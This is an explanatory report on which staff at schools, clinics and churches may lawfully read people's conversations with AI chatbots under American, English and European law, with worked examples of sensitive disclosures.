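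For more than a year, the federal government has enforced parents' access to school records unusually hard, mostly over records of pupils' gender identity. Some schools keep "gender support plans", which record the name and pronouns a pupil uses at school and whether the parents know, and store them apart from the main file. In April 2026 the Education Department found that four Kansas districts had violated FERPA with policies against telling parents about a pupil's gender identity or sexual orientation, according to *Legal Rundown*, published by the teachers' union NEA. The Justice Department sued one of the districts on 1 September (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues Kansas City, Kansas Public Schools*, 2026). In November the Education Department opened investigations into five more districts (listed in Gibbs, *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender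 Information*, 2026).

Both sides of this dispute seem to agree that keeping a record in a separate folder doesn't let a school refuse a parent's request to see it. In February, the California Department of Education told schools in its *Further Update Regarding FERPA* (2026) that parents can inspect a support plan wherever the school keeps it. The same reasoning would apply to a chat log that a school marks "confidential" or leaves with its vendor.

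It is disputed whether schools must give parents information they haven't asked for. NEA's *Biweekly Legal Rundown* (2026) argues that FERPA doesn't require it, and California has taken the same position in court. On 2 December the Justice Department issued an opinion, which isn't binding on courts, that schools can't use FERPA to withhold gender identity records from parents. But *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026) reports that even this opinion requires schools to hand over records "upon request". A parent who has never heard of the school's chatbot is unlikely to ask for its logs, though a request for all of a child's records would presumably include them.

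A parent can't sue a school under FERPA. The Department of Education investigates complaints, and the final penalty is the loss of federal funding. That loss would close many small public schools, but the government rarely comes close to imposing it.

Parents' rights under FERPA pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. The school may still share an 18-year-old's records with the parents if the student is their dependant for tax purposes, but it no longer has to. Before the rights transfer, a school can give pupils extra rights, such as access to their own logs, but it can't take rights away from their parents. These rules may change, since Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) listed negotiations on new FERPA rules for September.

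### Pupils under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires commercial online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate consent to share a child's information with third parties, unless the service depends on that sharing. They also can't keep the information indefinitely and must publish how long they keep it.

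A school can still consent for parents if the company uses the information only for education. Blasia Dunham of SchoolAI, which sells a classroom chatbot, points out that the amendments left this in place. The commission considered writing it into the rule but held off because the Education Department was planning changes to FERPA.

COPPA binds the company and doesn't restrict which teachers read a chat. Parents can also use it to get the text by asking the company to show them what it has collected from their child. If the school consented to the collection, the company should deal with the school rather than the parents, under the commission's guidance.

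### Asking pupils about sensitive subjects

Under the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, a school needs a parent's written consent before it can use federal education money to require a pupil to take part in a survey, analysis or evaluation that reveals information on any of eight subjects. These include mental health problems in the family, sexual behaviour and attitudes, religious beliefs, illegal behaviour and criticism of close relatives. For many other surveys on these subjects, the school must notify parents and let them opt their child out.

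Schools used to avoid the consent rule by making surveys optional. On 26 August 2026 the Education Department announced that it would treat optional surveys as required, because pupils may feel pressure to fill them in (Modan, 2026, *Mental health screenings, surveys require parental consent, Education Department says*).

A pupil who brings up her depression while asking for help with an essay has not been surveyed. But if the school sets its chatbot to ask every pupil each morning how they feel at home, that looks a lot like a survey. Software that scans all chats for signs of mental illness is harder to classify, because the law also covers an "analysis" that reveals such information. A school should ask its lawyer about this before buying the software, especially since the department seems to favor a broad reading.

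### State laws

FERPA lets states protect pupils more strictly, as the privacy lawyer Cody Venzke told a House committee in December 2025, and most states have passed student-privacy laws. Many of these laws regulate the companies that serve schools. California's 2014 law, which other states have copied, bars online education services from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising. Others, such as New York's and Connecticut's, regulate the contract between company and school. These laws have little effect on whether a principal reads a chat.

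Minnesota goes further. Since 2022, it has generally barred public schools and their vendors from monitoring what pupils type or view on school-issued devices, except for listed purposes such as teaching (with advance notice) or responding to a threat to life or safety. If a school looks because of such a threat, it has to tell the pupil or a parent within 72 hours, unless telling them would be dangerous. Few other laws require a school to tell the family that someone has looked.

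New rules often don't apply to existing contracts. New Mexico's proposed student-privacy rule, for example, wouldn't cover agreements that schools already have with vendors (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*).

### Searches by public schools

The Fourth Amendment binds public schools, as it does government employers. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), an assistant principal opened a 14-year-old's handbag after a teacher accused her of smoking, and found signs that she was selling marijuana. The Supreme Court upheld the search, ruling that a school needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that a search will turn up evidence of wrongdoing. The search must stay within what those grounds justify.

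A school that suspects a pupil of having a chatbot write Tuesday's essay could therefore read that day's chats about the essay, but it would have trouble justifying reading three months of conversations about other subjects.

Courts are stricter about a pupil's own phone. In *G.C. v. Owensboro Public Schools* (2013), staff caught a boy texting in class and read his messages. They said they were worried about him because of his history of drug use and suicidal thoughts. A federal appeals court held that this history didn't justify reading his messages when nothing that day suggested he was in danger or breaking any other rule.

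A pupil has a weaker claim to privacy in an account that the school owns and has warned them it may read. It is less clear whether a public school can use software to scan every pupil's chats without suspecting anyone. The Supreme Court has allowed random drug tests for pupils who play sports or join other extracurricular activities, but those pupils chose to take part, and a urine test doesn't reveal private thoughts as chats can.

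The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that take certain federal internet discounts to filter harmful images and to have a policy of monitoring pupils' online activity. Congress specified that the Act doesn't require anyone to track an identifiable user, so a teacher who walks around the room may be enough monitoring. Some schools nevertheless believe that federal law makes them read what pupils write.

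### Private and religious schools

FERPA does not apply to a school that takes no money from the Education Department. Under the current regulations, in eCFR's *Title 34*, a school isn't covered merely because its pupils receive help in kind, such as tutoring that the local district pays for. Many parish schools are in this position. If a school accepts even one grant from the department, FERPA covers the whole school.

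The limits on surveys also depend on the department's funding, and the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private schools. For a private school without that funding, the remaining limits are state law, whatever the school promised families in its handbook or enrolment contract, and COPPA, which binds the chatbot company. A private school's promise not to read pupils' chats may be more enforceable than the duties FERPA would impose.

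Parents at such a school have no federal right to inspect the logs. FERPA also doesn't stop the school from showing a pupil's chat to outsiders. The priest who runs a parish school could tell the head of another school what a pupil wrote, and the family might have no remedy unless state law or the contract forbids it.

### England

The Department for Education expects schools in England to monitor what pupils do online. Its statutory guidance, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, applies to state, private and religious schools, which must follow it unless they have a good reason not to. Under the guidance, schools should have appropriate filtering and monitoring, and should make a senior member of staff, the *designated safeguarding lead*, responsible for protecting pupils from harm. The department usually issues a new edition each September. The 2025 edition was the first to direct schools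 to the department's standards for generative AI.

The department published those standards in January 2025 and revised them in January 2026. They say that an AI product for schools should filter harmful content, record what pupils type and what it answers, and alert staff when something seems wrong. The revision added expectations about distress and emotional dependence. An English school that follows the standards will therefore probably have logs and at least one person who reads them.

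Schools don't have to read every conversation log. The department's separate standards on filtering and monitoring allow several methods, including having staff watch screens in the classroom. A village school with one computer trolley might rely mostly on this method.

Data protection law applies alongside the guidance and limits monitoring in schools much as it does in workplaces. But the Data Protection Act 2018 lets schools use sensitive information, such as a pupil's health or sexual orientation, without consent where they need it to safeguard a child.

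Under data protection law, the right to see a log belongs to the pupil. There's no fixed age for using this right, but a 15-year-old can usually do so alone, and a parent then needs the pupil's agreement. If a parent asks on a younger child's behalf, the school can withhold information about abuse when sharing it wouldn't be in the child's interests. A father who hits the child's mother might therefore get less from an English school than from an American one.

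Parents of pupils at council-maintained schools have a separate right to see their child's *educational record* within 15 school days, whether or not the child agrees. The record includes information that came from the pupil, so it may well include chats. Private schools and academies, which are state-funded but independent of the council, are exempt.

### When a 15-year-old writes about his sexuality

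Suppose a 15-year-old boy asks his school's chatbot how people know whether they are gay. He adds that his parents would throw him out if they knew. The school stores the chat under his name for a year.

| School | Staff who may learn of it | Parents who ask to see it | Telling parents who haven't asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public school | Those who need it for their work | Probably entitled to read it | FERPA allows it, but state law may not |
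| American private school without federal education money | Anyone the school chooses, subject to state law and its own promises | No federal right | No federal ban |
| English school maintained by a council | Those who need it to teach or protect him | May be entitled to it, unless it would be likely to cause serious harm | Only with a good reason, such as his safety |
| English academy or private school | The same | Usually need his agreement | The same |

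At the American public school, no staff member has an obvious reason to open the chat. If software flags the word "throw" and the counsellor sees the chat as a result, she can lawfully read it and talk to the student. She can't pass it to his football coach just because the coach is fond of him. The chatbot company can store the chat for the school but can't use it for advertising. COPPA doesn't apply because he is over 12, and the limits on surveys don't apply because he raised the subject himself.

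Courts have disagreed about whether a public school may tell parents that their child is gay. In *Sterling v. Minersville* (2000), a police officer threatened to tell an 18-year-old's grandfather that he was gay, and the young man killed himself. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution protected him from that disclosure. But in *Wyatt v. Fletcher* (2013), another appeals court ruled for two Texas coaches accused of telling a mother that her 16-year-old daughter was in a relationship with a woman. It found no clearly established right that stops a school from discussing a student's sexual orientation with a parent.

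The Supreme Court has since leaned towards parents. In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), it partly restored an order against California policies that kept schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition without the child's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court found that the parents would probably win on both religious freedom and their right to direct their children's upbringing. The decision was an emergency ruling about gender, and the Court might treat a rule protecting gay pupils differently. But a school can't safely promise this boy that his parents will never find out.

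State laws that make schools notify parents probably don't cover him, because Iowa's and Indiana's apply when a pupil asks to go by different pronouns. But if a transgender pupil asks the chatbot to use a new name, the school may not know about the request until somebody reads the log, and might then have to tell the parents.

In England, *Keeping Children Safe in Education* has advised that being gay isn't in itself a risk factor for harm, so the pupil's question about being gay doesn't on its own give the school a reason to contact anyone. His fear of losing his home is a matter for the safeguarding lead, who would normally talk to him about it before speaking to his parents. If his parents ask a council-maintained school for his record, his remark about being thrown out is the school's best ground for withholding the chat.

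Federal law allows the priest at the American parish school to open the chat without needing a reason and to phone the boy's parents that evening.

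## What clinics may read

A patient's question about drinking and sleeping pills can end up in three kinds of log, and American law treats each one differently. Suppose a practice with a doctor, a therapist, a nurse and a receptionist adds an AI assistant to its patient portal, the website where patients book appointments and see test results. What a patient types there becomes the clinic's health information. If she asks ChatGPT at home instead, the clinic doesn't see the conversation unless she brings it to an appointment. The staff also use a separate assistant for letters and notes, and its log contains both patients' details and the staff's questions about their own lives.

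The main federal law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It covers clinics of every size, except the few that never deal with insurers electronically, such as some therapists who take only cash. Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, staff don't need a patient's permission to use their health information for treatment, billing and running the clinic.

### Who in the clinic can open a patient's chat

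HIPAA limits most reading to the *minimum necessary*, meaning that a clinic must make reasonable efforts to use no more information than the purpose requires. The exemption for treatment covers only disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, according to the text of the rule in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The limit therefore applies when a therapist opens a patient's chat inside the practice, but not when the therapist sends it to the hospital treating the patient.

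The limit is a loose one, though. The Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, which enforces HIPAA, leaves each clinic to decide who needs what, and accepts policies that let clinicians see entire medical records for treatment. The clinic does have to decide by role. A reasonable policy for the small-town practice might look like this:

| Person | Access to a patient's chats |
|---|---|
| Doctor or therapist treating the patient | Full text |
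| Nurse | Full text for patients in the nurse's care |
| Receptionist | Requests for appointments and repeat prescriptions |
| Practice owner who doesn't treat the patient | None routinely, but particular chats to deal with a complaint |
| Outside computer contractor | Only what a repair requires, under a HIPAA contract |

The receptionist's access is the hardest to limit. A patient may ask to move Tuesday's appointment because her husband has found out about her drinking, but the receptionist needs to know only about the appointment change. In a small town, the receptionist may also be related to the husband. HHS expects clinics to restrict access to staff who need it for their role, but a chat tool may not let a clinic share only part of a conversation. The clinic could take bookings through a separate form so that the receptionist has no reason to open the chats.

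HIPAA's Security Rule also requires clinics to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, and to give each user their own login. Schools have no such duty under FERPA. If everyone at the practice uses the receptionist's password, the access log will attribute everything they read to the receptionist. Patients can't demand to see this log. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures to outsiders, but it leaves out disclosures for treatment and doesn't show who within the clinic viewed their records.

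HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025 but has since taken the final version off its current agenda. *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), by the EHR Association, a trade group for companies that make electronic health records, says the final version is delayed until July 2027 or later. The group also complains that the proposal would have clinics follow "authoritative source recommendations" on passwords without naming a source. The existing duties, including the access log, still apply.

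### When an employee is also a patient

People who work at a small clinic are often patients there too. If a nurse finds a lump and asks the patient portal's AI assistant about it, HIPAA covers the chat, so the practice manager isn't allowed to open it to find out why the nurse has been off sick.

If the nurse asks the staff assistant instead, HIPAA probably doesn't protect the conversation, because the law excludes employment records that a clinic holds as an employer. The manager may be able to read the conversation under the much looser workplace rules. Few people worried about a lump under their arm would think about this difference, so the practice should explain it to staff in advance.

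### Therapy notes and addiction records

HIPAA gives extra protection to *psychotherapy notes*. These are notes that a mental health professional writes to document or analyse what someone said in a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the medical record. Even a colleague at the same clinic usually needs the patient's written permission to read them.

A chat with the clinic's assistant probably doesn't qualify as psychotherapy notes, even if it feels like counselling. Software recorded it rather than a mental health professional, and no counselling session took place. The therapist's brief impressions therefore get more protection than a long chat in the patient's own words. If the therapist and the patient discuss a chat in a session, the therapist's separate notes on that discussion can qualify, but the chat itself remains an ordinary record.

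The benefits company NIS Benefits points out that records from federally assisted addiction programmes have their own strict federal protection. Staff can share a patient's record with colleagues who need it for their work on addiction care, but they usually need the patient's consent to send it elsewhere. HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule To Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (2024) required clinics with these records to update their privacy notices by 16 February 2026.

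The protection depends on who provides the care, not on what the patient writes. A patient who tells an ordinary family practice's AI assistant about her drinking usually doesn't get this protection, because the practice doesn't run an addiction programme.

### The patient's right to a copy

Patients can get a copy of the records a clinic uses to make decisions about them. If a therapist reads a chat and changes the treatment, the chat is surely one of those records. A chat that nobody opened may also be one if the clinic stores it in the medical record. The law firm Baker Donelson advises providers to check that their systems can find and produce everything this right covers. So someone at a clinic that uses an AI assistant has to know how to export one patient's conversations.

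Clinics will soon have 15 days instead of 30 to provide the copy, with one possible extension of 30 days, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) explains. HHS published the new Privacy Rule that sets this limit on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule also defines an electronic health record broadly enough to include information that clinicians and staff gather and consult, so clinics will find it harder to argue that a chat they read isn't part of one.

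Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, gives 19 July 2027 as the date by which clinics must comply. Gayed, who writes for investors, also describes a change that most coverage left out. To coordinate a patient's care, clinics will be able to share her information with social services and community organisations without her permission. If a patient tells the portal's assistant that she is about to lose her home, the practice could pass this on to a local housing charity, which in a small town might be her church.

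HHS's original proposal would also have lifted the minimum necessary limit for some care coordination, according to the law firm Fenwick. A practice should check whether the final rule lifts that limit before it sends anyone a whole chat.

The new rule also ends the form that patients sign to confirm they received a privacy notice. Clinics still need the notice and will have to update it, as NCPA's *The end of “sign here for HIPAA” is on the horizon* (2026) reminds pharmacists. Few patients read what they signed, but the form gave the receptionist a chance to mention that staff can read the chats.

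### The contract with the AI company

An AI company that handles patients' information for a clinic must sign a *business associate agreement*, a contract in which it promises to use the information only as agreed, to protect it, and to tell the clinic about any breach. If the clinic has no such agreement and a nurse pastes a patient's test results into the staff assistant, the clinic has probably broken the law, even if nobody at the company reads them.

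The plans a small practice is likely to buy may not come with a business associate agreement. At the start of 2026, OpenAI offered one for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and a health care version, but not for ChatGPT Business. Anthropic offered one for a version of Claude Enterprise, but not for Claude Team. Google's agreement covered the Gemini app on Workspace once an administrator had accepted the agreement. Microsoft's agreement, which was part of its standard business terms, covered Microsoft 365 Copilot but not the web searches that Copilot sends to Bing. These offers change, so the practice should check that its own agreement covers the exact product it uses.

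To handle patients' information lawfully with ChatGPT or Claude, a practice may have to move to a plan that lets it read far more of what people type.

A manager who reads the staff assistant's log will see both patients' details and colleagues' private questions. Under HIPAA, checking for misuse is part of running the clinic, so the manager doesn't need patients' permission but must limit the patient information they read to the minimum necessary for the check. Searching for test results that staff pasted into the wrong tool is therefore much easier to defend than reading a month of conversations. If a doctor relied on a stored answer to choose a patient's treatment, that patient may be entitled to a copy of the answer.

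### State laws on therapy chatbots

Some states regulate the chatbot itself. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from holding therapeutic conversations with clients. A therapist there can use AI for scheduling and notes but can't offer clients an AI counsellor between sessions. Nevada restricted the use of AI in mental health care the same year.

Utah generally forbids companies that supply mental health chatbots to sell or share what users type. One exception lets them share it with a health care provider who requests it with the user's consent. A Utah therapist who wants a patient's transcript from an outside company should therefore ask the patient first. Other states may adopt similar laws, so a practice should check its own state's current rules before using a chatbot.

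### Chats that patients bring with them

HIPAA doesn't cover a patient's own ChatGPT account, and the clinic has no right to look inside it. The patient decides what to show. She might show a conversation on her phone or send the practice a long log that includes private details about her family.

If a doctor puts a patient's entire sixty-page chat in the medical record, everyone with access to the record can read it. Her next doctor can too, because HHS allows a provider to pass on a complete medical record for treatment, including parts that came from somebody else. It's usually better for the doctor to read the relevant part on the patient's phone, with the patient there, and write down only what affects her care. That might be one line saying that a chatbot told her to halve her dose and that she did.

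A November 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association encourages clinicians to discuss chatbots and wellness apps with patients. A therapist can learn a lot by asking what a patient uses a chatbot for, without reading the transcript.

### Parents and the teenager's portal

HIPAA generally lets parents see the records of a child under 18. The main exceptions come from state laws that let teenagers consent to some kinds of care on their own, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections. A clinic can also decline to recognize a parent as the child's representative if it reasonably believes that the parent abuses the child or that recognizing the parent could endanger the child. The girl who asked her school's assistant about her violent father might therefore have had more protection if she had asked a clinic's assistant instead.

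A parent may already be reading a teenager's portal. Arvisais-Anhalt, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access*, cite an estimate that guardians use as many as 76% of teenagers' portal accounts. Clinics can give parents their own login, called a proxy account, which can show less than the teenager's. But only 0.3% to 10% of teenagers with portal accounts had a parent with a proxy account, so many parents apparently log in with their child's password.

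When a parent can log in to a child's account, the parent can read the child's conversations with the assistant and may be the one typing. A therapist who finds "I can't cope any more" under a 15-year-old's name could be reading the mother's words.

Even a clinic that notices the problem has limited options. Federal rules against *information blocking* forbid clinics to obstruct access to electronic records without a recognised reason. Preventing harm is one such reason, but it doesn't cover a clinic that only wants to protect a teenager's confidentiality or trust, as Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues explain. State and territorial consent laws still apply, but there are 56 different sets of them. Patients can ask a clinic not to share something, but the clinic can't "improperly encourage" them to ask, so a cautious doctor may be afraid to mention the option. HHS put off its latest proposals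 on information blocking in October (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*).

A youth health service in the Netherlands closes its portal to parents on the day their child turns 12. Until the child is 16, parents can regain access only with the child's permission, and a child who grants it can still hide the report of a single visit. Benjamins, de Vet and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Using a Client-Accessible Health Record*, interviewed 20 parents and adolescents about the portal, and both groups felt it gave them more control over their information. Only seven of the 20 were adolescents, and the study didn't test whether they told staff more as a result.

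American law gives parents stronger rights than Dutch law does, so an American practice can't copy the Dutch rule unchanged. It can offer every parent a proxy account, ask teenagers to change their passwords, and leave the AI assistant out of teenagers' portals until both have happened.

### Whether a therapist should read chats between sessions

A therapist may see a patient for one hour a fortnight, while the patient talks to the clinic's assistant most evenings. The chats could show that she has stopped sleeping, that the assistant has given her bad advice about her tablets, or that she has suicidal thoughts, which some patients don't admit on questionnaires. Reading the chats could also help with continuity. Patients and parents told Benjamins and colleagues that rereading their records helped them remember what they had discussed and prepare for the next visit, though this finding concerns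 their own reading, not a therapist's.

The main clinical objection to therapists reading every chat is that patients who know about it may be less candid, as the research on confidentiality suggests. The therapist would then learn little from the chats that doesn't come up in sessions.

Reading also takes time. A therapist whose 30 patients each have three chats a week would need seven and a half hours a week to read them all, at five minutes per chat. Most therapists in a small practice don't have a spare working day, so they would read some chats late and others never.

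An unread chat can be worse for the clinic than no chat. Suppose a patient asks the assistant on Saturday night how many tablets would be too many and dies on Sunday, and the therapist doesn't open the conversation until Tuesday. The family's lawyer would ask why the clinic had collected a warning that nobody read in time. Whether the clinic is liable would depend on state law and on what it had led the patient to expect. A clinic that advertises that its therapists review the chats is in a much weaker position than one that told patients plainly that they don't.

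For most patients, the best arrangement is probably for the therapist to read only what the patient chooses to bring, and to read it with them. This keeps much of the benefit for continuity and makes patients only slightly less candid. It doesn't help a patient who is hiding suicidal thoughts, so a therapist who is worried about a particular patient could agree with them to read more, at set times. Many therapists already have a similar understanding with patients about email. Whatever they agree, the patient needs to know in advance that nobody will read the chat over the weekend, and whom to call instead.

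## What churches may read

In the United States, a church can usually read whatever people type to its chatbot, and few laws limit what its staff do with it. HIPAA protects a patient's chats with a clinic, and FERPA limits where a school can send a student's chats, but Congress has passed no similar law for conversations with a church. European law is stricter, and so are some religious traditions, which made rules centuries ago to keep people's confidences from those with power over them.

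### An AI version of the pastor

Justin Lester, the pastor of a Baptist church in Vallejo, California, has built a chatbot that imitates him. He trained it on nearly two million words of his sermons, books, texts and emails, and hundreds of people have used it. *Can an AI pastor be a true spiritual guide?* (Bucar, 2026) mentions a woman who talked to it the night before heart surgery and another in despair over a lost job. The chatbot is busiest at about eleven at night, according to *Your Congregation Does Not Need a Second You*, a critical essay by another pastor (Levenstrong, 2026).

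Bucar, a professor of religion, writes that Lester checks the chatbot's transcripts every morning. Levenstrong describes a person who spent a night asking the chatbot whether they could still be saved if they lived as a woman. Lester read the transcript the next morning and said the chatbot had answered exactly as he would have. Both writers draw on Eli Saslow's profile of Lester in the New York Times of 30 July.

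Some people use the chatbot to avoid asking Lester himself. ABC7 San Francisco's *Vallejo pastor creates AI version of himself to help preach* (2026) quotes the church's event coordinator, who likes it for questions she is "too embarrassed to ask him". If Lester, who is presumably her boss, checks every transcript, he will see those questions anyway.

The chatbot's manner encourages people to confide. Levenstrong reports that Lester instructed it to speak in the first person and validate people's feelings, and that it tells strangers about his suicide attempt as if it were the chatbot's own. Zhan and colleagues found that sympathy and relatable stories draw personal details out of people. Lester surely means to comfort them, but the technique draws out those details whatever his motive.

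The chatbot runs on Delphi, a service designed for owners who read their chatbot's conversations. Delphi lists every chat with the newest first, lets the owner search for any word, and shows the person's email address and phone number beside the text. Owners can rewrite an answer after the chatbot has sent it and choose whether to tell the person. The company also recommends spending two minutes reading someone's latest chat before meeting them. That may be good advice for a business coach, but a pastor who follows it could learn about a member's affair just before meeting that member about something unrelated.

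In 2024 Delphi's co-founder said that owners could either review all conversations or switch on complete anonymity for users (Ladjevardian, 2024, in *Digital Identity Protection*). Anonymity would stop a pastor from phoning someone who seemed to be in danger.

### Other tools that churches use

Many churches have started using AI without deciding who may see what. In a survey of more than 600 pastors and church staff reported by Deseret News (2025), 61% used AI tools at least weekly, but most churches had no clear policy. A community of church leaders and a church technology website ran the survey, so it probably attracted enthusiasts.

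Rabbi Josh Fixler of Congregation Emanu El in Houston worked with a data scientist to build a chatbot called Rabbi Bot, which they trained on his sermons and writings, according to Axios' *Churches, including in Houston, turn to AI* (2025). A megachurch pastor in San Jose sells conversations with a bot version of himself for $49 a month, Axios' *Meet chatbot Jesus* (2025) reports, and Catholic apps help users prepare for confession.

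Lester has also built a separate system, PastorGPT, which more than 30 churches use. He told Bhutani (2026), a Wall Street Journal reporter, that it uses anonymised data to flag recurring themes. Last year it showed a surge in teenagers talking about bullying, so he wrote a lesson on it. This lets a pastor respond to a problem without opening anyone's conversation. It may work well in a youth group of two hundred, but in a group of six the theme probably comes from one child, and the other five may work out who it is during the lesson.

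Other products show the pastor members' habits. HolyJot says its *FaithAI* shows which members read Scripture consistently and who hasn't engaged in weeks. This is metadata, but a pastor may infer a lot when someone who used to open the app daily stops for a month.

Gloo, a Colorado company that serves over 140,000 faith, ministry and nonprofit leaders, wants to supply churches with nearly all their technology. Gloo's *How can I access an individual's interactions with our church?* explains that staff with permission can open a person's profile in its system for managing contacts and see every prayer request that person has sent. Staff can also read the person's whole text-message thread, which stays there unless the church deletes the contact. These messages go to the church rather than to a chatbot, but someone who sends a prayer request about a son's drinking may not expect the office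 to still have it years later.

Gloo's promises about its AI product, Ministry Chat, mostly concern outsiders. *Your Data is Safe & Private* guarantees that nobody will train AI models on a church's data and that other organisations can't see it. It calls chat history the church's intellectual property but doesn't specify which staff can open it. A church can find out with the purple tractor test. Gloo has lost $438 million over thirteen years, according to Religion News Service's *$438 million later, what does this faith-tech company actually do?*, so a church should also ask what would happen to its stored chats if somebody bought the company.

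Advice for churches tends to focus on what staff type into AI. Lattis warns in *AI, PRIVACY AND FAITHFUL STEWARDSHIP* that a church's authorised users may be able to see anything a colleague enters into its AI platform, and advises pastors to keep what members tell them out of AI altogether. That's sensible, but it doesn't protect members who type in their secrets themselves.

### What American law leaves to the church

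Suppose a woman asks her church's chatbot whether God will forgive an affair and whether she has to tell her husband, and the pastor reads the conversation the next morning.

HIPAA and FERPA don't apply to a church unless it also runs something like a counselling centre that bills insurers electronically or a school that takes federal education money. Most state consumer privacy laws exempt nonprofits. Colorado's law covers them, but generally only if they handle the data of 100,000 residents a year or make money by selling data.

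The woman could sue if the pastor told other people, but courts hesitate to judge how a church treats its members. In *Westbrook v. Penley* (2007), a Texas woman had told her pastor during a counselling session about an extramarital relationship. He was also a licensed counsellor. When she left the church, he wrote to the congregation about her conduct and told them to shun her. She sued him for negligence as a counsellor. The Texas Supreme Court dismissed the claim because it couldn't separate his duty to keep her secret from his church's belief that he had to disclose it.

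Leaving a church can give a member more legal protection. In *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville* (1989), elders told a congregation about a woman's affair after she had resigned. The Oklahoma Supreme Court held that she had consented to church discipline by joining and withdrew that consent by leaving, so the church could be liable for what it did afterwards. A member who learns that the pastor reads the logs might therefore want to resign before the elders next meet.

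Church employees can lack job protections that other employees have. Kristen Biel taught at a Catholic school in California, which didn't renew her contract after she told it she had breast cancer. She sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. In *Our Lady of Guadalupe School v. Morrissey-Berru* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that courts can't hear employment discrimination claims from teachers whose job includes passing on the faith. If a parish school reads about a teacher's lump in her AI conversation logs and lets her go, she may have no federal claim, even if the school has a hundred employees. The rule usually wouldn't cover a church's bookkeeper, whose work isn't religious.

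### Does clergy privilege cover a chatbot?

Every American state has some form of *clergy privilege*, a rule that keeps courts from forcing disclosure of what someone told a member of the clergy in confidence while seeking spiritual help. It generally covers rabbis and imams as well as priests. If the woman's husband files for divorce and his lawyer demands the chat, she might try to claim this privilege.

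The privilege probably wouldn't cover a chat that no pastor was expected to read, because software isn't clergy. *Heppner*, the ruling on a defendant's conversations with Claude, supports the same conclusion. But if the woman knew that her pastor read the transcripts every morning and was writing partly for him, her chat looks more like a letter to a pastor, which the privilege can cover. Having the pastor read the transcripts could therefore strengthen her claim, but having the office manager read them too could weaken it, since the conversation has to be confidential.

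A member might also be mistaken about who is answering. The rule in Texas and some other states protects a person who reasonably believes they are consulting a member of the clergy. Lester told ABC7 San Francisco that someone who used his chatbot thought they had been talking to him. A judge might find that belief reasonable if a church's bot had the pastor's voice and never identified itself as a bot. No court seems to have ruled on any of this, so a church shouldn't promise members that the privilege covers their chats.

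Even when the privilege applies, it may not stop clergy from talking. In *Lightman v. Flaum* (2001), a woman had confided in two rabbis about her marriage and religious observance. During her divorce, both rabbis gave the court statements about what she had told them, in support of her husband. She sued, and New York's highest court ruled against her, holding that the privilege is a rule of evidence and doesn't give people a right to damages from clergy who break a confidence.

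Reading logs can also create a duty to report. Most states require clergy to report suspected child abuse, often with an exception for what they hear in confession or a similar confidence. If a chatbot log falls outside the privilege, it probably falls outside the exception too. In 2025 Washington State passed a law requiring priests to report even what they heard in confession. A federal judge blocked that requirement before it took effect, and the state later agreed not to enforce it. A pastor who learned of abuse from a log would have a much weaker argument for staying silent than those priests.

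### Europe and the Jehovah's Witnesses case

The GDPR gives data about religious belief the same extra protection as health data, which could make it hard for a church even to keep a membership list. Article 9(2)(d) therefore lets a nonprofit religious body handle such data as part of its legitimate activities, with appropriate safeguards. The data must concern only its members, former members and people in regular contact with it, and the body can't disclose the data to outsiders without the consent of the people concerned. The United Kingdom has kept this rule.

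Suppose a woman's chat about an affair describes a husband who never comes to church and a man from another town. Even if she is a member, Article 9(2)(d) of the GDPR doesn't cover what she wrote about either man's health or beliefs. The church also needs one of the usual lawful bases, such as legitimate interests, so it has to show that reading the chat was necessary. The article requires "appropriate safeguards", and a login that the pastor shares with the youth leader is surely not enough.

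Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland kept notes on people they had visited while preaching from door to door, including their names, addresses, beliefs and family circumstances. In 2018 the European Court of Justice rejected the argument that these notes were purely private. It held that the community could be jointly responsible for them with the members who wrote them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even though it had no access to the notes and hadn't given written instructions about them.

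The case concerned preaching and was decided under an older law, but the GDPR defines responsibility in much the same way. If a parish asks volunteers to visit the sick and suggests that they summarise each visit with an AI assistant, the parish may be responsible for those conversations even if nobody in its office can open them. A pastor can't avoid that responsibility by choosing not to read them. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland hadn't violated the Witnesses' religious freedom by requiring them to get consent from the people they visited.

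Some churches have their own data protection law. The GDPR lets a religious body keep comprehensive rules it already had in 2016, as long as it brings them into line with the regulation. Germany's Catholic and main Protestant churches have done this and have their own supervisory authorities, so a parish there should start with its church's rules.

### How canon law separates conscience from governance

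The Catholic Church has long had to deal with people who hear secrets from those they hold power over. In the 19th century, some superiors of religious orders made members tell them their private thoughts and faults. In 1890 Pope Leo XIII forbade superiors in communities of women and of lay men to demand this. The present code of canon law, from 1983, has three rules on the subject.

Under Canon 630, members of religious orders may confide in a superior, but the superior may not induce them to do so in any way. Superiors also may not hear members' confessions unless the members ask of their own accord. Similarly, under Canon 985, the person in charge of novices or the rector of a seminary may not hear the confessions of students who live in the same house, unless a student freely asks in a particular case. Canon 984 prohibits a confessor from using what he hears to the penitent's detriment,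 even if nobody could find out. A confessor in authority can't use it in governing at all.

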